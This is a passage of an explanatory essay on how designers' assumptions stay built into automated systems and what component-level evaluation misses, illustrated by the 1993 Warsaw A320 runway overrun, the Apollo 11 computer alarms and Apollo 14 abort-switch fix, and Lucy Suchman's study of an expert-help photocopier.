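# How designers' assumptions persist in automated systems, and what evaluations of those systems miss

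## How a designer's decisions stay in force after the design is finished

An automated system is a machine or program that makes decisions or takes actions without a person choosing each one, such as an elevator controller, an airliner's braking computer or a chatbot. Its designers are the people whose choices determine how it behaves, including engineers, managers, model trainers and procedure writers. Its operators are the people who run it, supervise it or work beside it, such as pilots, clinicians and plant staff. Designers usually finish before operators start, sometimes decades before, so they have to decide in advance what to expect of the world and of operators, and what will count as success. A design assumption is anything they take to be true on those points that the system depends on to work correctly.

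Two fields have studied designers' assumptions closely. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines. Requirements engineering, a branch of software engineering, covers how to state what a system should achieve and how to turn that statement into a design.

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, argues that even highly autonomous machines carry human intentions and plans. He told MIT News in a Q&A that researchers who pursue full autonomy often overlook "the multitude of human intentions built into even the most autonomous systems". Operators therefore have to deal with the decisions of people who left long ago. When a pilot pulls a lever and gets no response, the cause may be a design decision made years earlier.

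Mindell gives the example of the Predator drone, which the US Air Force first envisioned flying without any human assistance but which takes hundreds of people to operate. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015), an excerpt from the book, describes a different arrangement for the undersea robot Jason. Jason hung on a cable below a ship, and even when it held a constant depth "automatically", a computer on the ship closed the feedback loop. The engineer Dana Yoerger wrote the navigation software, customized it for each trip and modified it constantly during a cruise. If an assumption in the software proved wrong, he could fix it during the same voyage, whereas an airline pilot fifty feet above a runway has no engineer available to change the software.

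The broad thesis is hard to dispute, because every artifact reflects somebody's intentions. It becomes useful when one asks which intentions a particular machine reflects, which of its parts reflect them, and what happens when one of those intentions is based on a mistake.

### What designers assume, and where the assumptions sit

A car's automatic handbrake, the running example in van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, shows how many assumptions a simple function can contain. The designers want the brake to release when the driver wants to start moving, but no sensor can detect that intention. They assume that the driver will press the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, so they have the controller release the brake when it detects that rise. But turning on the air conditioning on a hot day also raises the engine speed, so the brake can release when the driver doesn't intend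 to move.

That chain includes an assumption about the operator (drivers press the pedal when they want to start) and one about other systems (nothing else in the car raises the engine speed). Van Lamsweerde calls the assumption about drivers an expectation, because the designers depend on it and the controller cannot enforce it. Assumptions about the environment vary in strength. Some are laws of nature, but others, which van Lamsweerde calls domain hypotheses, can stop being true, such as the claim that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees.

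Designers also make assumptions about the goal. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes a theater that wants its booking system to allocate the best seats at each price first. That rule is right only if customers care most about the quality of each seat, but a party of six may prefer worse seats in one row.

These assumptions are found in different places, which affects who can find them later. Assumptions about the environment are usually in constants, thresholds and the choice of sensor. A designer who decides to measure engine speed, for example, has already decided what engine speed indicates. Assumptions about operators are in manuals, training courses and the list of inputs a machine accepts. Assumptions about other systems are in the interfaces between machines, or are not recorded anywhere because nobody considered the other system, as with the air conditioner.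 Assumptions about the goal are in the rule or score the system uses to rank outcomes.

In systems that learn from data, the training examples help keep a designer's assumptions in force. Mindell illustrated this in MIT News with an image search for "Grandma", whose top results all appeared white and middle class. Nobody had to specify that grandmothers look like that. Such an assumption is harder to find than a threshold written in a line of code, because it is spread across a whole collection of examples.

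### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined how designers' decisions affect people in a control room. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. A designer may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove that person from the system, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Bainbridge gave no figures for this. People who had collected such data were reluctant to publish it, since some types of error are reported more readily than others and investigators disagree about where an error began.

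The second irony is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the operator may get little support for them. In practice, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the operator's ability to do either.

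Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, but their skill fades without use. When experienced operators change the setting of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the output oscillates around the target. Experienced operators who spend years monitoring gradually become more like inexperienced ones. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Because operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual, yet lack of practice has left them with less.

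Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Vigilance experiments had found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect problems instead, but somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge said the operator has "an impossible task" if a company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the decisions, since the operator then has no basis for judging which of the computer's decisions to accept.

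Bainbridge acknowledged that the paper's remedies are partial. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators. But no one can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general strategies. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need intervention. Early automated plants benefited from the skills their operators had gained through manual control, which later generations of operators would not have.

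In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reviewed what had become of these arguments. Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the original paper by November 2016, and judged its concerns unresolved despite that research and many accident investigations. Strauch also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation. This is better evidence for the arguments than the citation count, which measures only influence. Accidents can confirm that the ironies occur, but they don't show how many other accidents the same automation prevented, so the review does not settle whether automation makes a given system safer overall.

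Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticize the field of human factors itself, arguing that it adopted the engineer's picture of a person as an unreliable component. They trace this to Paul Fitts, who in 1951 proposed comparing humans and machines function by function and giving each function to the better performer. In that picture, variation in how people work looks like a defect, and training, procedures, design and automation become ways to suppress it. Hollnagel and Dekker hold that this variation keeps systems running. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", the job as designers and managers suppose people do it, from "work-as-done", and say that there is always a gap between the two, which the people doing the work have to fill.

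Their best evidence is a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of teams in an operating room that had received new patient monitors. Before each operation, the teams had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and call up a particular window so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen, though the monitor never produced it without their help. Anyone who judged the monitor by whether surgery went well would have credited it with the staff's work.

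Hollnagel and Dekker call the designer's mental picture of the operator the "worker-as-imagined", a person who complies most of the time and becomes creative when necessary. This fits an irony Bainbridge had already noted, that operators are trained to follow instructions and then relied on to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker want managers to keep variation "within acceptable limits" and offer good questions to ask workers about obstacles and pointless steps, but they give no method for setting the limits. Some variation does contribute to accidents, as the Warsaw landing described below shows.

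### The formula of Zave and Jackson

Requirements engineers have a compact way to show where an assumption enters a design. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997 in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*:

**S, K ⊢ R**

R is the requirement, the result that people want in the world. S is the specification, which states what the machine must do at its boundary, given its inputs. K is domain knowledge, statements about the world that are true regardless of what the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the statement on its right from the statements on its left. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) interprets the formula to mean that the requirement comes true if the environment behaves as described and the machine meets its specification.

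Jackson, who writes E where the formula here has K, gives the example of an elevator. The requirement is that a rising car should stop at the floor. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so its specification is to run the motor upward and switch it off when the sensor comes on. Whether this meets the requirement depends on two facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If worn parts let it coast 10 inches instead, it stops 1.75 inches too high and passengers trip on the step, even though the controller has met its specification exactly.

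*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes Zave and Jackson's five conditions for completing requirements work. The customer must accept the requirements (R) as expressing everything desired, and somebody must have "validated (checked informally)" each statement about the environment (K) as true. The specification (S) must be confined to things that the machine and its environment share. The last two conditions require proofs that R follows from S and K, and that S and K do not contradict each other. These proofs are formal, but their premises about the world depend on people's informal checks. If a statement in K is false, the proofs remain valid but stop applying to the situation at hand.

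Jureta points out that without K no relevant problem remains, since designers could then choose a specification without considering the conditions in which the machine will work. Zave later put it more strongly, writing on a personal web page about the 1997 paper that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

K, the designer's description of the world, can be wrong in less obvious ways than failing to account for a worn brake. One is that its terms may be imprecise. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson blames the lack of an explicit rule for what "shut" meant and how to recognize it. K may also be true on the day of installation and become false later, because the machine changes its surroundings.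 Jackson notes that K has to describe the world as it will be with the machine running, and that human habits and skills are notoriously hard to predict. If designers count on a practiced plant operator to take over, for example, K slowly becomes false as the system causes the operator's skill to fade.

### The landing at Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway, and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

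An A320 slows down with three sets of equipment. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels have brakes. Reversers that open in flight are a serious hazard. The FAA's *Unwanted In-Flight Thrust Reversal of Turbojet Thrust Reversers* (2024) is an entire circular on how manufacturers can show that they have dealt with it. The A320's designers kept the spoilers and reversers locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. Their specification, S, came to this:

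- The spoilers, once the crew selects them, extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears compress, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both main gears turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers, once the crew selects them, deploy only if both shock absorbers compress.
- The wheel brakes, in their primary mode, work once the wheels on both main gears exceed 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.

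The requirement, R, is that spoilers and reversers stay shut in the air and open promptly when the crew selects them on the runway. K must state that in the air no load compresses the shock absorbers and the wheels do not spin, and that on the runway the aircraft's weight compresses both shock absorbers and the wheels spin. S and K together then imply both parts of R.

An earlier aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach, so the Lufthansa crew added speed as a margin, as the airline's manual allowed. They passed 50 feet at 159 knots, when the reference speed was 130, with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit. To counter a crosswind, they touched down with one wing low. The right main gear met the runway 770 m past its threshold, and the nose wheel followed three seconds later. A second after that, the crew had the reverser levers at full, but the spoilers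 and reversers did not deploy. They began to work only after the left shock absorber compressed, nine seconds after the first contact and 1,525 m along the 2,800 m runway. The wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway at 72 knots.

Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying about 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes, which left some 9 tonnes on all the wheels together. Compressing both main shock absorbers takes more than 12 tonnes. By this estimate, the sequence would have started about four seconds late even with the wings level. The wheel-speed condition did not prevent the delay, because the tires in contact with the runway were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water without spinning up) and the left wheels were still off the runway for part of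 the time.

For those nine seconds the machine met S, because it kept the equipment locked while the signals were absent. The half of K about flight remained true, and so did the half of R that it supports. The half of K about the runway was false, and the aircraft slid with its spoilers and reversers shut. In van Lamsweerde's retelling, the false premise is that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This account is correct but incomplete, because the reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone and spinning wheels would not have released them. To the crew, "on the ground" meant that they had felt the touchdown, but in the braking logic it meant a load on both sides. "Shut" had a similar double meaning at Three Mile Island.

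The effect of the logic on the stopping distance can be calculated. Leyman guessed some aerodynamic values from experience, and the resulting model placed the point where the aircraft slowed to 70 knots within 2 m of the actual point, a close fit, though to only one landing. If the only change is to remove the braking delay, the aircraft stops after 2,745 m, with well under 100 m of runway left. (Leyman's discussion cites 2,510 m, but in the accompanying table that figure also removes the aquaplaning.) Speeds within Lufthansa's limits would have reduced the distance to 2,225 m, and a runway without aquaplaning would have reduced it to about 2,350 m. The official inquiry attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and listed the aircraft's design among the factors that affected their actions. Leyman saw no benefit in isolating one cause, and the figures support that view.

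The pilots departed from what Airbus assumed pilots would do, partly because they followed their airline's instructions. Leyman calculated that the logic would work up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left 3, in winds that might gust by far more. Lufthansa's manual also gave no method for working out how much extra runway the added speed would use, though it had corrections for lesser matters such as icing. Touching down on one wheel in a crosswind was apparently company practice too. But the pilots also departed from both Airbus's assumptions and Lufthansa's instructions by continuing with a tailwind beyond the limit when they could still have abandoned the landing. The crew manual's description of the brakes was also unclear. Ladkin rewrote it in a formal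 notation in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, which helped to expose ambiguities and gaps.

| Kind of assumption | What the design or procedure relied on | Where it sat | What happened at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A landed aircraft presses on both main gears | The 6,300 kg threshold | The wings still carried most of the weight |
| Environment | Wheels on a runway spin | The choice of wheel-speed sensors | The tires aquaplaned |
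| Operators | Pilots keep to the speed and tailwind limits | Crew manuals, which disagreed | The crew exceeded both |
| Other systems | The airport supplies current wind data | Approach procedures | The tower's data arrived late |
| Goal | Keeping the equipment shut in flight outweighs letting a crew force it open | The absence of an override | The crew had no way to release it |

Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa afterwards recommended less than full flap in extreme weather, and that Airbus added logic to reduce lift immediately on touchdown. Both changes make K, the assumption that a landed aircraft presses on its wheels, more likely to hold, but they leave the locks in place.

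### Local evaluation and evaluation in context

The formula separates two ways of judging an automated system. Local evaluation asks whether a component meets S, or whether a single decision scores well on its own measure, without considering the surroundings. An engineer could feed the signals recorded at Warsaw into the A320's braking logic on a test bench, and the logic would pass every check by keeping the spoilers locked for nine seconds and then releasing them. Jackson counts it as a merit of specifications that programmers can establish whether their software is adequate without mentioning the environment or the customer's wishes. Programmers also use local evaluation to catch programming errors, which matter because a true K doesn't help if the machine fails to meet S.

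Evaluation in context checks whether K is true where the system operates and whether R comes about. It tests the machine together with its operators, other machines, institutions and conditions of use. For the A320, that would mean testing a landing at the highest speed any airline permits, with one wing low, on a flooded runway, after an outdated wind report. Not every check requires a flight. Someone could have found the 3-knot margin by comparing Lufthansa's manual with the limits of the braking logic.

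S is often incomplete for systems that learn from examples, because nobody has written down the right output for every input. Developers then score the system on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. The claim that the proxy rises and falls with R becomes another statement in K, and a local evaluation relies on it without testing it.

Jackson observes that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, so neither proof nor testing can make K complete. A finding that the software meets S holds as long as the software and the equipment it runs on stay the same, but a finding about K can stop being true even if nobody changes the machine. This can happen when an airline rewrites its manual or when operators have gone a few years without practice.

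## The Apollo lunar landing computer, 1969 to 1971

Six Apollo crews landed on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, each in a two-person lunar module whose guidance computer had about 76 kilobytes of memory. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory in Cambridge designed and programmed the computer, and Grumman Aerospace built the module. The laboratory's programmers followed the landings live over a loudspeaker connected to mission control in Houston. During the Apollo 11 descent in July 1969, they heard that their computer was overloaded. During Apollo 14, in February 1971, they had about four hours to prevent a faulty switch from aborting the landing.

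### Who would fly the landing

*Digital Apollo* (Mindell, 2008) traces a dispute that began with test pilots and continued with astronauts, who wanted to be more than "spam in a can" aboard an automatic machine. The engineers were building a computer that could carry out the whole landing. *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (Eyles, 2004) describes the landing programs that resulted. Don Eyles, who wrote part of them at the laboratory, said in a lecture at MIT that NASA wanted a balance between trusting the computer with everything and making the crew constantly check and adjust it.

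The programs divided the work differently in each phase:

- **Braking (program 63).** The computer steered and throttled the engine for about eight minutes. The crew had to give permission for ignition and, later, for the computer to use altitude readings from the landing radar.
- **Approach (program 64).** The computer tilted the craft so that the commander could see the ground ahead, and displayed an angle. By looking along a scale on the window at that angle, the commander could see where an automatic landing would end, and could move the target with a hand controller.
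- **Final descent (program 66).** The commander tilted the craft with a joystick and changed its rate of descent with a switch, by one foot per second per flick. The computer adjusted the thrust to hold that rate.

Mindell recounts that all six commanders took over from the automatic mode and landed with a hand on the joystick. The computer still controlled the thrust, and the autopilot held the craft steady when the commander released the joystick. A manual landing therefore also depended on the software until touchdown.

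### How the computer ran out of time

The computer could work on only one job at a time. Its operating program, the Executive, always ran the job with the highest priority and suspended the others. Each job kept a block of memory for its intermediate results until it finished. The Executive could assign eight basic blocks, plus five larger ones for jobs with vector calculations. The longest job, Servicer, calculated the craft's position and then its guidance, throttle and steering commands. A clock started a new Servicer every two seconds, whether or not the previous one had finished.

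The overload came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need only to find the command module after leaving the Moon. Their checklist called for turning it on just before the descent and setting its mode switch to AUTO or SLEW, the settings in which the computer did not control it. Eyles thinks the purpose was to have the radar warm if the crew had to abort and to keep its antenna from moving needlessly.

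In those settings, one electrical supply powered the sensors that measured the antenna's two angles, and another provided the reference signal for converting their output into numbers. Both supplies alternated 800 times a second. The document that defined the interface required them to have the same frequency but did not require them to rise and fall together (to be in phase). The timing gap between them depended on when the computer sent its first synchronizing signal, and on Apollo 11 it was evidently close to the worst possible value. The converters could not find an angle that matched the signals, so they kept sending the computer pulses to correct its count, at up to 6,400 a second for each angle.

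The computer stopped other work for one memory cycle, 11.7 microseconds, to count each pulse. The maximum loss was therefore:

**2 angles × 6,400 pulses per second × 0.0000117 seconds = 0.14976 seconds in every second, or about 15%**

The actual loss was slightly smaller. Tillman (1969), in *Simulating the RR-CDU Interface*, reports tests at Grumman in which the converters slowed down whenever the count changed direction. Eyles considers Grumman's figure of 13.36% the best estimate for the flight. Whether the computer could absorb that loss depended on what else it was doing:

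| Stage of the descent | Spare time in normal operation | Spare time after a 13% loss | Alarms on Apollo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, before the landing radar locked on | Over 15% | Over 2% | None |
| Braking, with landing radar data | About 13% | About zero | None |
| Braking, with an extra altitude display | 10% or less | At least 3% short | Two |
| Approach | Less than 10% | More than 3% short | Three |

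The computer had 10% of its time to spare, or 0.2 seconds in each two-second cycle, but the pulses took about 0.27 seconds. Servicer was therefore still running when the clock started the next copy of it, and the unfinished copy kept its memory. Unfinished copies accumulated until the Executive had no memory block left for a new job. It then displayed an alarm and restarted the software. The alarm was 1202 if the Executive had run out of basic blocks, or 1201 if it had run out of large ones.

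A restart cleared every job from the queue, then resumed only those the programmers had marked as essential, each from its last recorded safe point. Only the newest of the accumulated Servicers resumed.

The first 1202 alarm came 316 seconds after ignition, when Buzz Aldrin had called up a display comparing the altitude measured by radar with the computer's estimate. The computer restarted, which removed the display, since it was not essential, and ended the overload. Aldrin called the display up again, got another 1202, and told Houston, "It appears to come up when we have a 1668 up", using the display's code.

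In the approach phase, the essential jobs alone overloaded the computer, and three more alarms followed within about 40 seconds. Eyles says that the restarts that came with these alarms could clear the queue but not reduce the load. Tillman says they helped slightly, because discarding unfinished work occasionally lengthened Servicer's two-second cycle. At about 650 feet, Neil Armstrong took manual control of the craft's attitude to fly past a rocky crater, which also gave the computer less to do. No more alarms occurred, though when Tillman's group reproduced the fault on a simulator, they got one even in the final descent.

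NASA stated in its mission report of November 1969 that the alarms had not affected guidance and control. But Armstrong said afterwards that clearing the alarms had kept most of the crew's attention inside the cockpit, and that he thought this was why they could not study the landing site. The approach phase existed largely to let the commander do so.

### The decision to continue

A few weeks before the flight, mission controllers unnecessarily called off a simulated landing, as *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call* recounts. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had not recognized a program alarm. An article quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Apollo 11*, gives his reasoning: "Something was going on we didn't understand, so I thought we should abort." Aborting was a sensible rule for an unknown fault, but only the controllers were unfamiliar with this alarm.

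Gene Kranz, the flight director, then told them to write down every possible computer alarm. Garman, a NASA engineer who supported Bales from a back room, responded by writing a list by hand, according to Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman*. Eyles writes that Bales had taken part in a review of the alarms, which found it was safe to continue after a 1202 unless the alarm came too often or the craft left its planned path.

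When the first 1202 appeared in flight, Garman said "go", and Russ Larson of MIT gave a thumbs-up because, he said later, he was too scared to speak. Bales passed on the decision, which reached the crew about half a minute after the alarm. Nobody involved knew what was causing the overload, but they could still decide because the review had left them only two things to watch, the frequency of the alarms and the path of the craft. They soon had evidence about the path when the engine throttled down exactly on time, which would not have happened if the guidance system had been having trouble.

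The simulation had tested the controllers together with the computer, so it exposed a gap in their procedures that a test of the software alone would have missed. It could not have exposed the radar fault because the simulators did not reproduce that interface accurately enough.

### The overload the designers expected and the cause they missed

Two weeks after the landing, George Cherry, who directed the landing software project, explained the alarms to NASA in the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969). The programmers had known overload was dangerous. In simulations, they took processor time away from the software without specifying a cause. They revised the code until it could lose about 10% of its processor time during landing, with a display running, without raising an alarm, but the radar took more than that in the actual landing.

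The restart system then kept the landing going, although its designers had been thinking mainly of other failures. About a year before the flight, the programmers had been asked to make the software survive the computer being turned off and on during a landing. They tested this by pressing a restart button on their simulator at random moments. The system worked on Apollo 11 because it did not depend on anyone having predicted the cause of a restart.

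The assumption about the radar was much more specific. In Zave and Jackson's formula, K included the statement that the radar would place no significant load on the computer while the computer was not controlling it. Nobody checked that statement against the crew's switch settings. The two electrical supplies met their interface document, which required only matching frequencies, so checking either one against it would have found nothing wrong. Engineers had seen the phase problem while testing an earlier lunar module at the launch site and documented it, but nobody corrected it. Other people knew what a 15% loss would do to the landing program, but Cherry wrote that the two groups "never got together on the subject".

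The restart system's success doesn't show that it would have handled every overload. Tillman thought its limit was hard to state. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance, later found that if the loss of computing time came and went, an old Servicer could resume and send out-of-date steering commands. In November 1968 the laboratory had proposed a more thorough solution, a guidance cycle that would lengthen when the computer was busy, but the proposal was rejected the following January.

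A second error in Apollo 11's documents concerned the descent engine. Its interface document listed a 0.3-second delay between a throttle command and the engine's response. Grumman's Tillman noticed large throttle oscillations in the flight records only after Apollo 12, and Klumpp traced them to an improved engine whose delay was about 0.075 seconds. Eyles had programmed a correction for 0.2 seconds because the oscillations had seemed to disappear at that value in a simulation. But the simulated engine used the documented 0.3 seconds, so the test relied on the same false premise as the code. Klumpp's analysis showed that correcting for the full 0.3 seconds would have made the throttle unstable. Eyles concludes that following the document would have forced Apollo 11 to abort, and invites someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics.

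### The abort switch on Apollo 14

On February 5, 1971, about four hours before Apollo 14 was due to descend, controllers in Houston saw that the lunar module's computer was registering an abort command. Neither Alan Shepard nor Edgar Mitchell had pressed the abort button. NASA's *Lunar Module Performance* records that the signal came back three more times and that the crew cleared it each time by tapping the panel. IEEE Spectrum attributes the signal to a loose ball of solder in the switch.

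The software's designers assumed that a signal from the abort switch meant the crew wanted to abort, much as the designers of the automatic handbrake assumed that engine speed meant the driver wanted to move. A false signal had no effect before the descent, but once the engine was running, it would make the computer abandon the landing and steer the lander back to orbit.

*LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission* (Drake, 1971) describes five remedies that engineers at MIT and NASA thought of, three of which they tried on the laboratory's simulator. The simplest was to switch off a flag that permitted aborts, but the crew could do so only after ignition. MIT found a way to prevent a false signal from ending the landing before then. The software did not check the abort switch if an abort program was already running, and it identified the current program by a number stored in memory.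 If the crew replaced that number with the number of an abort program, the computer would skip the check but continue to run the landing program.

The first simulated landing with this method crashed. The false program number also blocked the automatic increase to full thrust, and increasing the thrust by hand did not set the flag that started guidance. The simulated craft therefore kept pointing in its initial direction until it hit the Moon. The engineers added a step to set the flag, and the next run landed. The final procedure had four parts:

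1. About four minutes before ignition, enter the abort program's number, 71.
2. Twenty-six seconds after ignition, move the throttle to full by hand, then set the flag that starts guidance.
3. Switch off the flag that permits aborts.
4. Restore the landing program's number, 63, so that the computer processes the landing radar's data correctly.

The transcript *Day 5, part 3* (Woods, Feist and colleagues, 2020) shows that Houston first read the crew the simpler remedy. Houston read them the replacement about half an hour before ignition, after the craft had come around from behind the Moon. Mitchell repeated the numbers back, and Houston corrected his mistakes. Engineers at MIT kept testing variations, including a restart partway through the procedure, until about 20 minutes before the descent.

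The crew made the 61 keystrokes without error and landed. The keystrokes left the main computer unable to perform an abort, so the crew would have had to rely on a separate and much smaller backup computer if they had needed to turn back.

### What access to the designers made possible

MIT News' *Landing Apollo via Cambridge* credits the workaround to Eyles, who had written the code that monitored the abort switch. Someone with only the crew's manual could hardly have known which memory location to change. The engineers also needed those four hours, a computer whose working memory the crew could change from a keyboard, and a simulator, which they had set up two hours earlier in case of trouble. During the Apollo 11 alarms, the programmers in Cambridge had no time to contribute, so the controllers depended on what they and the designers had worked out beforehand.

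Access to the designers helped Apollo 11 before it left the Moon. George Silver, an expert on the module's guidance system, heard the alarms while watching the landing on television at home and remembered the earlier launch-site tests. After further analysis in Cambridge, he reached MIT's representatives in Houston the next morning, less than an hour before liftoff. The crew ascended with the radar switch set to avoid the false pulses. For later flights, NASA changed the checklist and the programmers changed the software to block the pulses.

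Sometimes designers are available, but nobody thinks to consult them. On an unmanned test of the lunar module in January 1968, engineers delayed the flow of fuel to the engine because they were worried about a leaking valve. The software registered the slow start as an engine failure and shut the engine down. Eyles writes that the programmers could easily have extended the waiting time, "but nobody told us". After Apollo 11, Cherry proposed "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff. He also asked that hardware engineers examine the crew's checklist, which he said could have prevented the alarms.

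## A photocopier that guessed its users' plans: Lucy Suchman's study

Unlike Apollo's crews, who could radio the people who had designed their computer, someone stuck at an office photocopier usually has nobody to call. In the early 1980s, Xerox tried to build the designers' help into the machine. The company competed by adding functions to its copiers, but this made them harder for customers to use, as Duguid (2012) recounts in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*. Longer instructions risked overwhelming customers, so Xerox attached a computer and screen to a large copier. The computer ran an "expert help system", a program meant to work out what the user was trying to do and display the right instruction at the right moment.

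Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, reported what happened when people used the photocopier in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), her doctoral thesis, which became a book in 1987. She had begun with about 20 hours in offices, watching newcomers use the same copier with written instructions. Users had complained that it was too complicated, which puzzled its designers. Suchman was as confused as the newcomers, and decided she needed video she could replay. According to Duguid, one of her recordings shows a senior computational linguist at the center and Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, struggling so badly with a copying job that it looks like deliberate comedy.

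### How the help system chose its instructions

The user first answered questions on the screen, such as whether the original was bound, how many copies to make and whether to print on both sides. The program turned the answers into a job description and used it to select a plan, a series of steps the designers had written for that kind of job. It then displayed the instructions a few at a time. The last instruction on each display called for an action the machine could detect, such as closing a cover, loading paper or selecting a button on the screen. When the machine detected that action, the display changed.

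For one page of a bound document, the plan had six steps:

1. Set the control panel.
2. Tell the user to raise the document handler, a feeder for loose sheets that covered the glass.
3. Tell the user to place the original on the glass and slide a cover over it.
4. Make the machine ready to print.
5. Tell the user to press Start.
6. Print.

After each change in the machine, the program worked backward from the last step until it found a requirement that the machine had not yet met, then displayed the instruction for that step. This saved users from reading instructions they had already carried out. When one pair found that their original was larger than standard paper, they went back to the questions and asked for a reduction. The handler was still up and the cover still closed, so the program skipped straight to Start. The machine kept no record of the first attempt and could not detect whether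 there was a page on the glass. The designers had assumed that a closed cover meant the user was ready to print, which was true in this case.

Later in the job, the same method failed. The pair wanted two-sided copies, which the copier could make only from loose sheets fed through the handler, so they first made a loose master copy of their bound document. The two-sided copies they made from it had the pages in the wrong order, and they wanted to repeat that second stage. But their job description still listed the original as bound, so the program displayed instructions to raise the handler and start another master copy. One of them tried opening and closing part of the machine, saying, "Maybe it'll think we're done." Suchman notes that this would have worked if she had opened and closed the inner cover as well. Eventually they changed the job description to say that the original was not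 bound.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the designers' domain knowledge (K) included the assumption that the job description matched what the user wanted to do next. This was true when the pair filled in the form, but became false once they were holding a loose copy.

### Four columns and a three-page document

Suchman studied first-time users because the system's designers intended it to need no introduction. She chose tasks that had given new users trouble in real offices, then filmed the participants as they attempted them without her help. She encouraged people to work in pairs. Two people who share a job have to tell each other what they think is happening, so she could follow their reasoning from their conversation without prompting them.

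She set out each transcript in four columns. The first held what the users did that the machine could not detect, including everything they read, said and pointed at. The second held the few actions it could detect, and the third held what the machine displayed or did in response. The fourth held the designers' rationale for that response. Only the contents of the two middle columns passed between the users and the machine.

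The pair in the table below wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. On earlier copiers, people placed pages on the glass one at a time. This one required the whole stack at once. The screen displayed this instruction, but nothing on the tape suggests that the pair read it.

| Users' actions the machine could not detect | Actions it could detect | What the machine displayed or did | Designers' rationale |
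|---|---|---|---|
| They assume that pages go in one at a time | They put page 1 in the handler | It displays the instruction to press Start | The user has loaded the document |
| They look for a Start button on the copier, then find it on the screen | They select Start | It makes four copies and displays the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| One asks, "So it made four of the first?", looks at the screen and says "Okay" | None | The display stays the same | The originals are still in the handler |
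| She holds page 2 over the handler and asks whether the screen tells her to put it in yet | She has taken out page 1 | It displays the instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| She treats page 2 as the start of another round | She puts page 2 in the handler | It displays the instruction to remove the originals again | There is an original in the handler |
| She says that she has moved the original and put in the second one | None | The display stays the same | The originals are still in the handler |

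The mistake happened in the first row, but nothing signaled it to the users or the program. The handler's sensor gave the same signal for one page as for three, so the program moved on to Start. The users took the new instruction as approval of what they had just done. When one of them said what she thought was happening, the screen displayed a message that the machine had made the copies, which was true whether the job was page 1 or the whole document. By the last row, the users thought they had finished their part and were waiting for the machine to copy page 2, but the program could not go on until somebody emptied the handler.

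All those responses followed the specification. An engineer testing the help system could have put one sheet in the handler, checked that the Start instruction appeared and recorded a pass. But K contained the false statement that paper in the handler meant the user had loaded the entire document. Suchman concedes that designers could easily add a test for more than one sheet. They might have used the answer to an opening question, which asked roughly how many images the user wanted to copy. But she replies that an observer learns about the mistake from what the users say, and that a test is a substitute for hearing them. Some versions of the problem will be easier to test for than others.

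### An instruction that came back

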